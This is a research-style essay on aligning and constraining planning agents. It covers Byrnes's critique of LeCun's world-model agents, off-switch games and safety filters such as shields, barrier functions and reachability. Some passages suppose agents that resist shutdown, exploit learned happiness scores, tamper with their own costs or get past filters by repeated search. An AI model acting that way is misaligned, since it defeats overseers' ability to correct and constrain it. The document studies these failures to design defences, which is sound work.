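Byrnes has two objections to leaving those three drives out: the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals create the same problem. For example, an agent that wants to design a better solar cell does better if nobody can switch it off. He also doesn't think treating the agent well would be enough. A person with no concern for others may behave kindly to gain someone's trust, then stop once kindness no longer benefits them.

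How much this objection matters depends on what the agent can predict. A planner that looks two seconds ahead, with a world model that covers only floors and furniture, can't predict that blocking a charging point would help it tomorrow, so the objection is weak against the robot arms that researchers have tested so far. But LeCun wants agents that plan over long periods and understand people, and the critic is meant to make distant consequences affect the current choice. An agent like that could find plans such as blocking the charging point.

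### A learned score for human happiness

Could social drives outweigh the selfish ones? LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them:

1. The robot records video as it moves around.
2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are happy, whether it is in company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain.
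3. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
4. They train a network to predict this score for any frame.
5. They freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

This score has to generalise twice. First, the frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any people rated. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they constantly thank it. The network might give that scene top marks for company, interaction, happiness and praise, and detect no pain. Second, the critic has to predict the score for plans unlike any the agent has tried, such as those using a newly invented technology.

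Both problems get worse because the agent searches for low costs. An agent whose objective favors films of happy people might start editing its own films and discover that certain odd textures raise the score far more than any real scene does. Freezing the network doesn't help, because it stays wrong about those textures. The planners that exploited errors in their world models found bad plans in much the same way.

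One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module would probably receive the latent state instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help with the first problem, but thought it would make the rating harder. A vector of unlabelled numbers is harder for people to judge than a picture of someone smiling, and the meaning of those numbers may change as the encoder learns while the cost stays fixed.

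Byrnes argues mostly from invented cases, but there is experimental evidence for the general pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large network as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller networks to imitate its scores. They then generated $n$ answers to a question, picked the one that the smaller network liked best and checked it with the large one. The true score of the chosen answer followed a curve:

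$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection moves the answers away from ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the true score peaks when the agent picks from about 150 answers. If it picks from 10,000, the true score is 19% lower, even though the smaller network gives the answer a higher score. Larger imitating networks did better. A designer with a learned cost could therefore limit the search, but would need an independent measure of the true score to know where to stop.

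Another option is to penalise plans unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this but warns that the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

### Leventov's Altruism Controller

Roman Leventov replied in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) by proposing an additional module, the Altruism Controller. It would record how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost of a plan, in each kind of situation and at each level of planning. For example, saving power might normally dominate when a robot plans how to move its arm, and making people happy when it plans its day. If self-interest weighed unusually heavily in a plan for the day, the module would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

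This could catch the robot that plans to occupy the charging point, because hunger would contribute far more than usual to that plan. It probably wouldn't catch the heroin plan, because the controller depends on the same learned score that Byrnes expects to fail. That score would rate the plan as extremely good for people, so the social terms would appear to dominate.

Leventov proposes to address that failure by adding critics that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, psychology, physics and other fields. He admits that people disagree about those standards and that a network trained on examples might not be able to learn them. A reader replied that it was unclear what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov developed the idea further in a later post. He also concedes that the controller could fail, and that an agent able to tamper with its own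 parts could tamper with the "immutable" cost. His proposal is best understood as an extra check, which might be worth having if the social score were already fairly reliable.

### LeCun's answers

LeCun's 2024 slides respond to general questions about the risks of AI. They don't mention Byrnes, but several of the answers are relevant to his points.

| Byrnes's point | LeCun's position in 2024 | How far it answers the point |
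|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drives give an agent reasons to seek control | Intelligence doesn't go with a desire to dominate | It doesn't, because the agent in Byrnes's argument seeks control as a means to something else |
| Nobody knows how to write a cost that makes an agent care about people | People will design its goals and guardrails, as they already design laws | Very little, since LeCun's own list of open problems includes learning the cost module |
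| A learned score fails in unfamiliar situations | Trial and error, with tests in sandboxes | Partly, because tests can find failures in the situations they include |
| The critic misjudges unfamiliar plans | Adjust the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted | Partly, because the correction comes after the agent has acted |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a system can make mistakes without affecting the outside world. LeCun relies on sandboxes, yet in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the sandboxes of the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 "leaky and horribly designed".

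His comparison with law has some basis, since legislators do write objectives and limits for companies, which can achieve more than any single person. But companies pay lawyers to find gaps in those laws, and legislators take many years to close them, while courts settle unclear cases in the meantime. An agent that plans thousands of times an hour could find gaps much faster than people could close them.

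Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about the order of work. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, and thinks researchers should halt the rest of the work until they know how to make the species care about people. He accepts that human kindness is some evidence that a solution exists, but notes that this kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other people. LeCun has shown no sign of agreeing to that order, and told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

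LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which is trying to build these systems commercially. He is its executive chairman. Observer reported in June 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion and planned applications in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. It says it aims to build systems that "are controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In remarks published by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, LeCun called the approach "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. These statements don't give a cost function, so they don't answer Byrnes. The company may not need an answer for its near-term products, since an engineer can write limits on temperature and pressure for a chemical plant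 without defining human happiness.

Curiosity remains difficult even there. LeCun and Manyika discuss an agent that tries actions whose outcomes it can't predict well, so that it can correct its world model. A guardrail is least reliable for those actions. LeCun's 2024 list of open problems includes both objectives for curiosity and ways to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain, and these conflict. A designer could let the agent explore only in a simulator or a fenced area, but it would learn little about the people and places outside.

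### Agents that are uncertain about their objective

LeCun's agent treats its costs as correct. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed an alternative in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives, much as a state estimator does over possible states.

Their 2017 paper *Inverse Reward Design*, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, treats the objective that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer chose it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations and weak evidence about others. If $w$ is a possible true objective and $\tilde w$ the written one, the agent calculates:

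$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The term $P(\tilde w \mid w)$ is high when following $\tilde w$ in the designer's original setting would have produced good results according to $w$. Suppose a designer develops a delivery robot in a building with no flower beds and tells it to minimise travel time. That instruction would have worked equally well there whether or not the designer cared about flowers. When the robot later meets a flower bed, it is therefore unsure whether the designer cares about flowers, and a cautious planner goes around the bed. The paper tested this in a simulated grid where lava appeared only after the designer had written the objective.

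In an assistance game, a person and a robot interact over time and share one objective, but only the person knows it, so the robot learns it from what the person does. The person also has a reason to teach the robot. For instance, the person might take the long way around a flower bed while the robot is watching, to show it that the flowers should not be trampled.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also led by Hadfield-Menell, asks when such a robot would let a person stop it. Suppose the robot could take a short cut over some plants. It thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody minds, in which case the short cut is worth +10, and a 30% chance that somebody does, in which case it is worth −20. It has three options:

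- If it goes ahead, the expected value is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a person who always decides correctly, the person allows the short cut only when it is good, so the expected value is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$.

Waiting is worth 6 more than the best alternative. If $U$ is the unknown value of the action, the general formula for this gain is:

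$$\text{gain from deferring} = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

If the person never errs, the gain can't be negative. This partly answers Byrnes's worry about control, because the robot now treats an attempt to switch it off as useful information about its objective.

However, the gain falls to zero when the robot is certain, and real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the values become:

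| Robot's confidence that nobody minds | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 6.35 | Waits |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.45 | Waits |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.40 | Goes ahead |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.50 | Goes ahead |

The robot stops deferring to the person when its confidence exceeds about 97.4%, because the harm the person would prevent is then smaller, on average, than the benefit the person would wrongly block. A delay that reduced the robot's expected utility would lower this threshold.

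An agent in an assistance game becomes more certain about the objective as it learns, but if its list of possible objectives leaves out the true one, more evidence can make it confident in a wrong one. Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives examples in which an agent with a mistaken prior or model ignores a command to shut down. The approach also needs a model of how people's actions reflect their wishes, and that model has to generalise to unfamiliar cases, just as Byrnes's happiness score does.

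Objective uncertainty also conflicts with LeCun's insistence on a fixed intrinsic cost, since a fixed cost can't be updated with evidence. A designer could combine the two by fixing simple limits, such as the 0.8 m distance, and giving the agent a belief over the task objective. The robot would then stay uncertain about flower beds but not about whether it may run into people.

### Changing the objective without retraining

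A written objective has the practical advantage that people can replace it. The strongest evidence comes from V-JEPA 2-AC, where Assran and colleagues changed a robot arm's task by giving the planner different goal pictures, with no further training.

An agent may still fail to achieve a new goal it is given, though. The arm, for example, usually failed to grasp a box. The planner's clearer advantage over a trained policy is that it can be given new kinds of rules, as in Bar and colleagues' navigation tests.

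A new objective can also use only information that the state contains. LeWorldModel's latent state held a cube's position but little about which way it faced, so an operator could ask for the cube to move left but not to face left. Even with complete information, a new objective may measure progress badly, as the one in Lee and colleagues' maze did.

A less visible problem is that components trained on the old objective still reflect it. LeCun's critic predicts future costs as they were defined during its training. Suppose an operator switches a delivery robot from saving time to saving energy, and the robot compares a ramp with a flat corridor. Within its planning horizon, the ramp uses 4 units of energy and the corridor uses 5.

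| Route | Energy within the horizon | Old critic's estimate of the rest, in seconds | Total with the old critic | True energy for the rest | True total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 4 | 20 | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Corridor | 5 | 30 | 35 | 6 | 11 |

The robot takes the ramp because the old critic still scores the faster route higher, although the corridor uses much less energy. The operator changed the objective correctly, and the new one would appear in the log. The problem is worse for the habits in LeCun's Mode-1, because the policy would keep producing the old actions without using the new objective at all.

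Proposals can also carry over old goals, as they did when Liu and colleagues had a planner reuse recorded actions. A planner that searches from scratch avoids this problem, but it exploits errors in the world model more easily than other kinds do.

The claim that people can swap objectives without retraining therefore holds best for an agent with a short task, no critic and a state that contains what the new goal refers to. In other agents, the developer has to retrain or remove every part that learned from the old objective. Even when nothing needs retraining, the developer has to repeat the safety tests, because a new objective leads the search to different plans, which may involve situations that the world model predicts poorly.

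## Enforcing constraints with penalties, filters and shields

A guardrail is meant to keep constraining an agent when an operator gives the agent a new objective. A soft penalty may fail to do this, because the agent weighs the penalty against the reward from the new task.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose an agent can gain 10 points on its task by breaking a limit, but a soft penalty deducts 5 points. The agent breaks the limit because it still ends up 5 points ahead. With a hard constraint, the planner removes that action before it compares scores, so the size of the gain doesn't matter.

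A designer could raise the penalty until violations no longer improve the robot's score, but the penalty needed depends on the alternatives. In the lobby, a penalty of 100 points per metre kept the robot off route A when it lost one point per second. Suppose cleaners block part of the lobby and the fastest permitted route takes 100 seconds instead of 55. Route A would then save 60 seconds for a shortfall of 0.5 m, so the penalty would have to exceed 120 points per metre. At 100 points, the robot would take route A and drive within 0.3 m of someone, even though it had passed every test before the cleaners arrived.

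A hard constraint can instead leave the agent with no permitted action. If a person steps to within 0.5 m of the robot, every action, including standing still, may break the 0.8 m limit at the next step. The planner might then choose the smallest possible violation or hand over to a fallback such as braking. Uncertainty makes the problem worse because almost every action carries some collision risk, and requiring zero risk would rule out all of those actions. Designers therefore use chance constraints, which allow a small probability of violation.

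### Limits on average cost

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost and a budget:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le B$$

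Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, $B$ the budget, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later steps count less. A common training method subtracts a soft penalty, $\lambda$ times the cost, from the reward. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the average is under, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight.

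The budget limits only the average number of violations per trip. Suppose route A saves 15 seconds but counts as one violation, and the budget is 0.1 violations per trip. Because each violation saves time, the best policy uses the whole budget and takes route A on one trip in ten, chosen at random.

A limit on average cost can also allow rare disasters. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall on every trip, at a cost of 1 each time, while another does no damage on 999 trips and injures someone on the next, at a cost of 1,000. Both robots meet a limit of 1 per trip on average. A designer can separate them by limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of trips, which is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second. But a developer needs many trips to estimate that figure, and the training data may contain no injuries.

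### Shields computed from a rule

A shield enforces a rule at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, introduced the method for agents that learn. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "at the next step". A program then computes which actions the rule permits in each state.

A water tank, which the paper also uses as an example, shows how this works. Suppose the level $\ell$ must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To protect the valve, it must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "one second later", the rule is:

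$$\mathbf{G}\,(0<\ell<100) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

together with a matching clause for opening the valve. The designer also supplies a rough model of the tank. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, depending on how much hot water people use. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre a second.

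1. The program lists every combination of water level (in whole litres), valve setting and time since the last switch.
2. It marks the combinations that break the rule.
3. It also marks any combination in which every available valve setting could lead to a marked one if water use is as unfavourable as possible.
4. It repeats step 3 until it finds nothing new to mark.
5. In each unmarked combination, the shield permits only the settings that are certain to lead to another unmarked one.

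At 93 litres, the shield lets the agent open the closed valve, because three seconds of inflow can raise the level to at most 99. At 94 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed, because the tank could reach 100 before the agent is allowed to close the valve again. A check of only the current level would accept 94 litres.

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Both methods can protect an agent that has only just started to learn, whereas an agent trained with a constrained Markov decision process usually has to experience violations to estimate their cost. But the protection depends on the model's accuracy. If a new pipe that isn't in the model adds 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can overflow the tank. Shielding also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because ten variables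 with 100 values each have $10^{20}$ combinations, compared with a few hundred for the tank.

### Control barrier functions

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't list all their values. Engineers often limit them with a control barrier function, $h(s)$, which is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge. The filter allows $h$ to shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

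$$\dot h(s) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer chooses. For a minimum distance from a person who is standing still, $h$ is $d - d_{\min}$, and a robot approaching at speed $v$ reduces it by $v$ metres each second. The condition becomes:

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the robot may approach at 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, 0.5 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. Even if it always moves at the highest permitted speed, its margin above the minimum distance shrinks from 1.5 m to 0.55 m after one second and 0.20 m after two, and never reaches zero.

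The filter then executes the permitted action closest to the one the planner proposed. At a distance of 2 m, it leaves a proposed speed of 1 m/s unchanged and cuts 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. The robot slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly at the limit.

This simple version assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.13 m to stop, so it can stop in time from 2 m away. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 2.25 m and would hit the person, although the filter approved its speed. The designer can include the stopping distance in the function:

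$$h = d - d_{\min} - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $b$ is the deceleration the robot can rely on. With $b$ at 0.5 m/s², the highest safe speed at 2 m is about 1.2 m/s.

The robot's permitted speed also depends on the person's movement. If they walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the simple rule allows it only 0.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m. Closer than 1.5 m, the permitted speed is negative, so the robot has to back away, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. A valid barrier function has to guarantee that a suitable action exists in every state within the limit, and finding such a function is usually the hard part.

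### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function from a model of the system. The designer supplies only a margin function, $\ell(s)$, which measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once the failure has happened. The method then finds a safety value $V$ that satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

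where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, failure has become unavoidable.

Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at 3 m/s. Each second it can slow down by 1 m/s, and it then moves at the new speed. Let $\ell$ be its distance from the wall, with negative values for positions beyond the wall.

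| Starting distance | Distance after 1, 2 and 3 seconds of braking | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2, 1, 1 m | 1 |
| 3 m | 1, 0, 0 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 0, −1, −1 m | −1 |

At 2 m the robot hasn't touched anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. A computer calculates this by setting $V$ equal to $\ell$ everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. For the robot at 2 m, $V$ goes from 2 to 0 to −1 and then stays at −1.

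The solution also supplies a fallback policy, which always takes the action with the highest safety value. A least-restrictive filter lets the planner's action through if the next state's value is above a small threshold, and otherwise runs the fallback. $V$ depends on the worst moment, unlike an average cost, so safe steps can't offset a crash.

An exact solution needs a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million cells and six need a trillion. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network on a discounted version of the equation:

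$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution if the network can represent it. A network only approximates that solution, so the exact method's guarantee no longer holds.

### Filters inside a learned world model

Nobody has a simple equation for how sweets fall out of an open bag, so Nakamura and colleagues did the reachability calculation in the latent space of a learned world model.

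1. They trained the world model on recorded robot movements, including failures.
2. People labelled the camera images that showed a failure, and a classifier learned to produce the margin $\ell$ from the latent state.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm solved the safety equation using the world model's predictions, without further risky trials on the robot.
4. During use, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow each proposed action and switches to the fallback if its safety value is too low.

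The first test compared this latent filter with one that received a simulated car's exact position. From 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid an obstacle, the latent filter kept it safe in 240 and the exact-position filter in 246. Learning from images therefore reduced safety only slightly in a simple, well-covered environment.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the safety value showed at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, while the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. The team also compared a soft penalty, a method based on constrained Markov decision processes and the latent filter, with 50 attempts each:

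| Method | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Constrained method, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Constrained method, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty failed as the points example suggests. The team had tuned its weight, but the policy still learned to lift the green block even when this knocked over a red one. The constrained method was very sensitive to its threshold, and the stricter setting stopped most of the work but added little safety. The latent filter did best overall, although 50 attempts are too few to show that its 20% failure rate is really lower than 22% or 28%. That rate would also be unacceptable for most real hazards.

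On hardware, a Franka Research 3 arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The training data comprised 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers deliberately used a flawed task policy, which had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end because they trained it on an internally sealed bag. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle, and the fourth emptied 24% of the bag. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

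The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but not with bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the stiffer bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the world model had never learned how stiffer bags move. In another test, they trained the world model on a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left. The filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Gaps in the training data can therefore make a filter too permissive or too cautious.

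### When the model predicts an escape that doesn't exist

Seo and colleagues showed how such a gap can make a dangerous action look safe. Their simulated car had two areas to avoid, but the world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one of them. In the model's predictions of the car entering that area, the car suddenly appeared in a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on these predictions would learn that entering the area does no harm.

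Their filter therefore treats disagreement among its predictors as a second constraint. If $u$ is the disagreement, the margin function becomes:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest permitted disagreement and $\kappa$ a scaling constant. The margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. Because the safety equation looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer get back to familiar ones.

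In a simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed, for example by letting the top block fall, in 41% of attempts with no filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty constraint. The share of attempts that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. A variant that didn't separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished. On a real Franka arm playing Jenga, the new filter prevented more collapses than the original in replays of 50 recorded failures.

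But the predictors can agree and still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected on a slippery patch. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state $\hat z$ with the one the encoder then produces from the camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius $q$, and takes the worst safety value within that distance of the next prediction:

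$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

The error rose as soon as the car reached the slippery patch, so the filter steered away in time. The team also tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, counting a miss as a failure. Across 480 runs, they replayed recorded successes and failures under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with delayed camera images. When the images were 10 steps old, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best rival filter.

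The method takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as competing methods but within the arm's 67-millisecond limit. It responds only after an error, as does any check against what actually happened, and Cao and Bansal describe it as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee.

### Smaller corrections and changeable limits

The original latent filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes full control. On a bag-lifting task, this prevented a spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed a version that instead searches for the smallest change to the planner's proposed action that keeps at least a set fraction of the safety value the fallback would achieve.

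For this to work, the safety value has to show which actions are slightly safer than others. A failure classifier outputs almost the same number for every state on one side of the boundary, so the value gives little warning before it changes sharply. The team trained a smoother margin function from the same safe-or-failed labels. They also trained the value on actions the task policy would take, not just the fallback's. The real arm completed the task safely 80% of the time, up from 38% with abrupt switching.

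A latent filter normally has to learn a new safety value for every new limit. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set the limit with an image of the outcome to avoid. The margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to the image's latent state. During training, the algorithm treats randomly chosen recorded images as forbidden, so the trained filter can accept a new image without retraining.

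In a simulated driving task, the adjustable filter kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single fixed limit, so the added flexibility did not visibly reduce safety. In a test that replayed 30 recordings of a real robot arm sweeping small objects towards a forbidden part of a table, it kept the objects out more reliably than a set of three fixed filters. However, users can only forbid outcomes similar to images in the world model's training data, and the similarity measure required recordings with labelled object positions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues the same flexibility with limits that people state in words.

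### Backup controllers

A simpler approach is to give the agent a backup controller that engineers understand well. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture to do this in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple one before the system reaches a state it couldn't recover from. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the older 747's control laws. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the decision module, but the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

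Mootz and colleagues describe how such a switch works. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, avoids every failure and reaches a resting condition that it can maintain. For a robot, that might mean braking to a standstill without touching anything. The filter accepts an action only if it leads to a recoverable state, and otherwise runs the backup for one step.

A refusal never makes a recoverable state unrecoverable. The backup already had a safe path to rest, so after one step it only has to follow the remainder of that path. The same argument applies at each step, so the system stays recoverable as long as the filter doesn't accept a bad action. In the team's maze simulation, the backup was a brake. In all 2,500 runs they checked, the ball stopped and had no later contact.

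A filter that relies on a single backup is more cautious than full reachability. If the only backup is braking, a robot at 1.5 m/s that needs 1.13 m to stop counts as unrecoverable when a box is 1 m ahead, even if it could easily steer around the box. Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that stops while its pan of wax is on the hotplate lets the wax overheat, and one that goes limp while holding a glass drops it. Some systems therefore need a trained backup. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains one for a robot hand. Its critic uses the full simulated state during training, but the backup needs only information available on the real robot.

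The backup also has to survive whatever disables the main controller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared power problem can make otherwise isolated components fail together. Two controllers that use the same camera have a similar weakness.

### When a filter can keep an agent safe

All these filters rely on the same argument. Suppose the agent starts in a set of states $S$ that contains no failures. If every executed action keeps the agent in $S$, the agent never fails. The agent stays in $S$ if the designer has stated the hazard and the filter can observe it, every state in $S$ has a safe fallback, the filter's model predicts the next state well enough, and every action goes through the filter.

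The first condition is the easiest to overlook. A filter that prevents the red blocks from falling would let the arm crush the green one, because nobody listed that as a failure. Some hazards also depend on unobservable properties, such as the temperature of the wax. Even when a hazard is visible, the encoder may not preserve it. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and found that 96–97% of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one in the ordinary world model, compared with 44–46% for an encoder trained only on safety. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse all those safe actions to block every dangerous one.

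A filter that refuses too many actions can make the agent useless. In the maze, for example, the ball reached far fewer goals with the ordinary world model's filter than with the separate encoder's. Operators might respond by switching the filter off.

The fallback condition rules out many limits that seem reasonable. "Stay 0.8 m from people" doesn't define a suitable set $S$, because a robot can be 0.9 m away and moving too fast to stop. The set has to account for speed and for people who walk towards the robot. The robot may have to stay out of a corridor if it would have no way out. *Physical AI* also points out that a filter that solves an optimisation problem needs a separate fallback for when the calculation fails.

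A model doesn't have to be perfect if the designer knows how wrong it can be. Suppose the predicted next state is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the safety value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states. Then:

$$V(s_{\text{true}}) \ge V(s_{\text{predicted}}) - L\,\varepsilon$$

so it is enough to require a predicted value of at least $L\varepsilon$ instead of zero. If $L$ is 1 and the error is at most 0.1 m, the filter needs an extra 0.1 m. The fallback has to meet the stricter requirement as well, which makes $S$ smaller. The slippery patch and the M&M's bags broke this condition because the error was larger than anything in the data used to choose the threshold.

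Finally, the planner must not be able to bypass the filter. A filter that checks only planned actions would miss actions that LeCun's agent takes by habit, so the filter should sit directly in front of the actuators, and the agent's software shouldn't be able to change the filter's settings. Repeated attempts can also get past the filter, since a long search is likely to find an action that it wrongly approves. A designer can limit the number of attempts or run the fallback after the first refusal. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and list planner-proposed actions as future work.

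## Checking actions with an independent model

The filters on robot arms and cars guard against a few hazards that their designers listed, such as a spill or a collision. Two proposals apply the same idea to much more capable agents, whose actions might include writing software or ordering DNA. In both, a separate model evaluates the agent's proposed actions, so nobody has to understand the agent's network. Guaranteed Safe AI requires a proof that the agent stays within its limits. Scientist AI relies on an honest estimate of the probability of harm.

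### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of systems that add a separate world model, a safety specification and a verifier to an agent. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the agent meets the specification according to the world model. The water-tank shield has simple versions of all three in its rough model, its rule and the program that works out the permitted settings.

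In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to a policy $\pi$ in a world model $m$. The number might be the probability that a robot hurts nobody for a year. The verifier calculates this number or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies only if the result is acceptable.

The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

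| Component | Weak option | Intermediate option | Strong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | 2: natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | 6: comprehensive rules written by hand |
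| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Learned robot models such as V-JEPA 2-AC would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. An untrusted AI could search for the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

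Nothing comparable protects the specification. The paper offers a starting definition of harm, under which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a household robot gives a patient a painkiller that makes her drowsy, an outcome worth 0.7, when another drug would have left her alert, at 0.9. The robot harmed her if the default is 0.8, but not if the default is untreated pain, at 0.4. Whether an action counts as harm can therefore depend on the default, which someone has to choose for every situation the robot may meet.

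### What a certificate asserts

A certificate asserts that the agent meets a particular specification in a particular world model. It doesn't assert that the model matches the world, or that the specification covers everything people care about. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm under the model is at most one in a million, and engineers put the chance that the model is inadequate at one in a thousand. An inadequate model might allow any amount of harm, so the total bound is:

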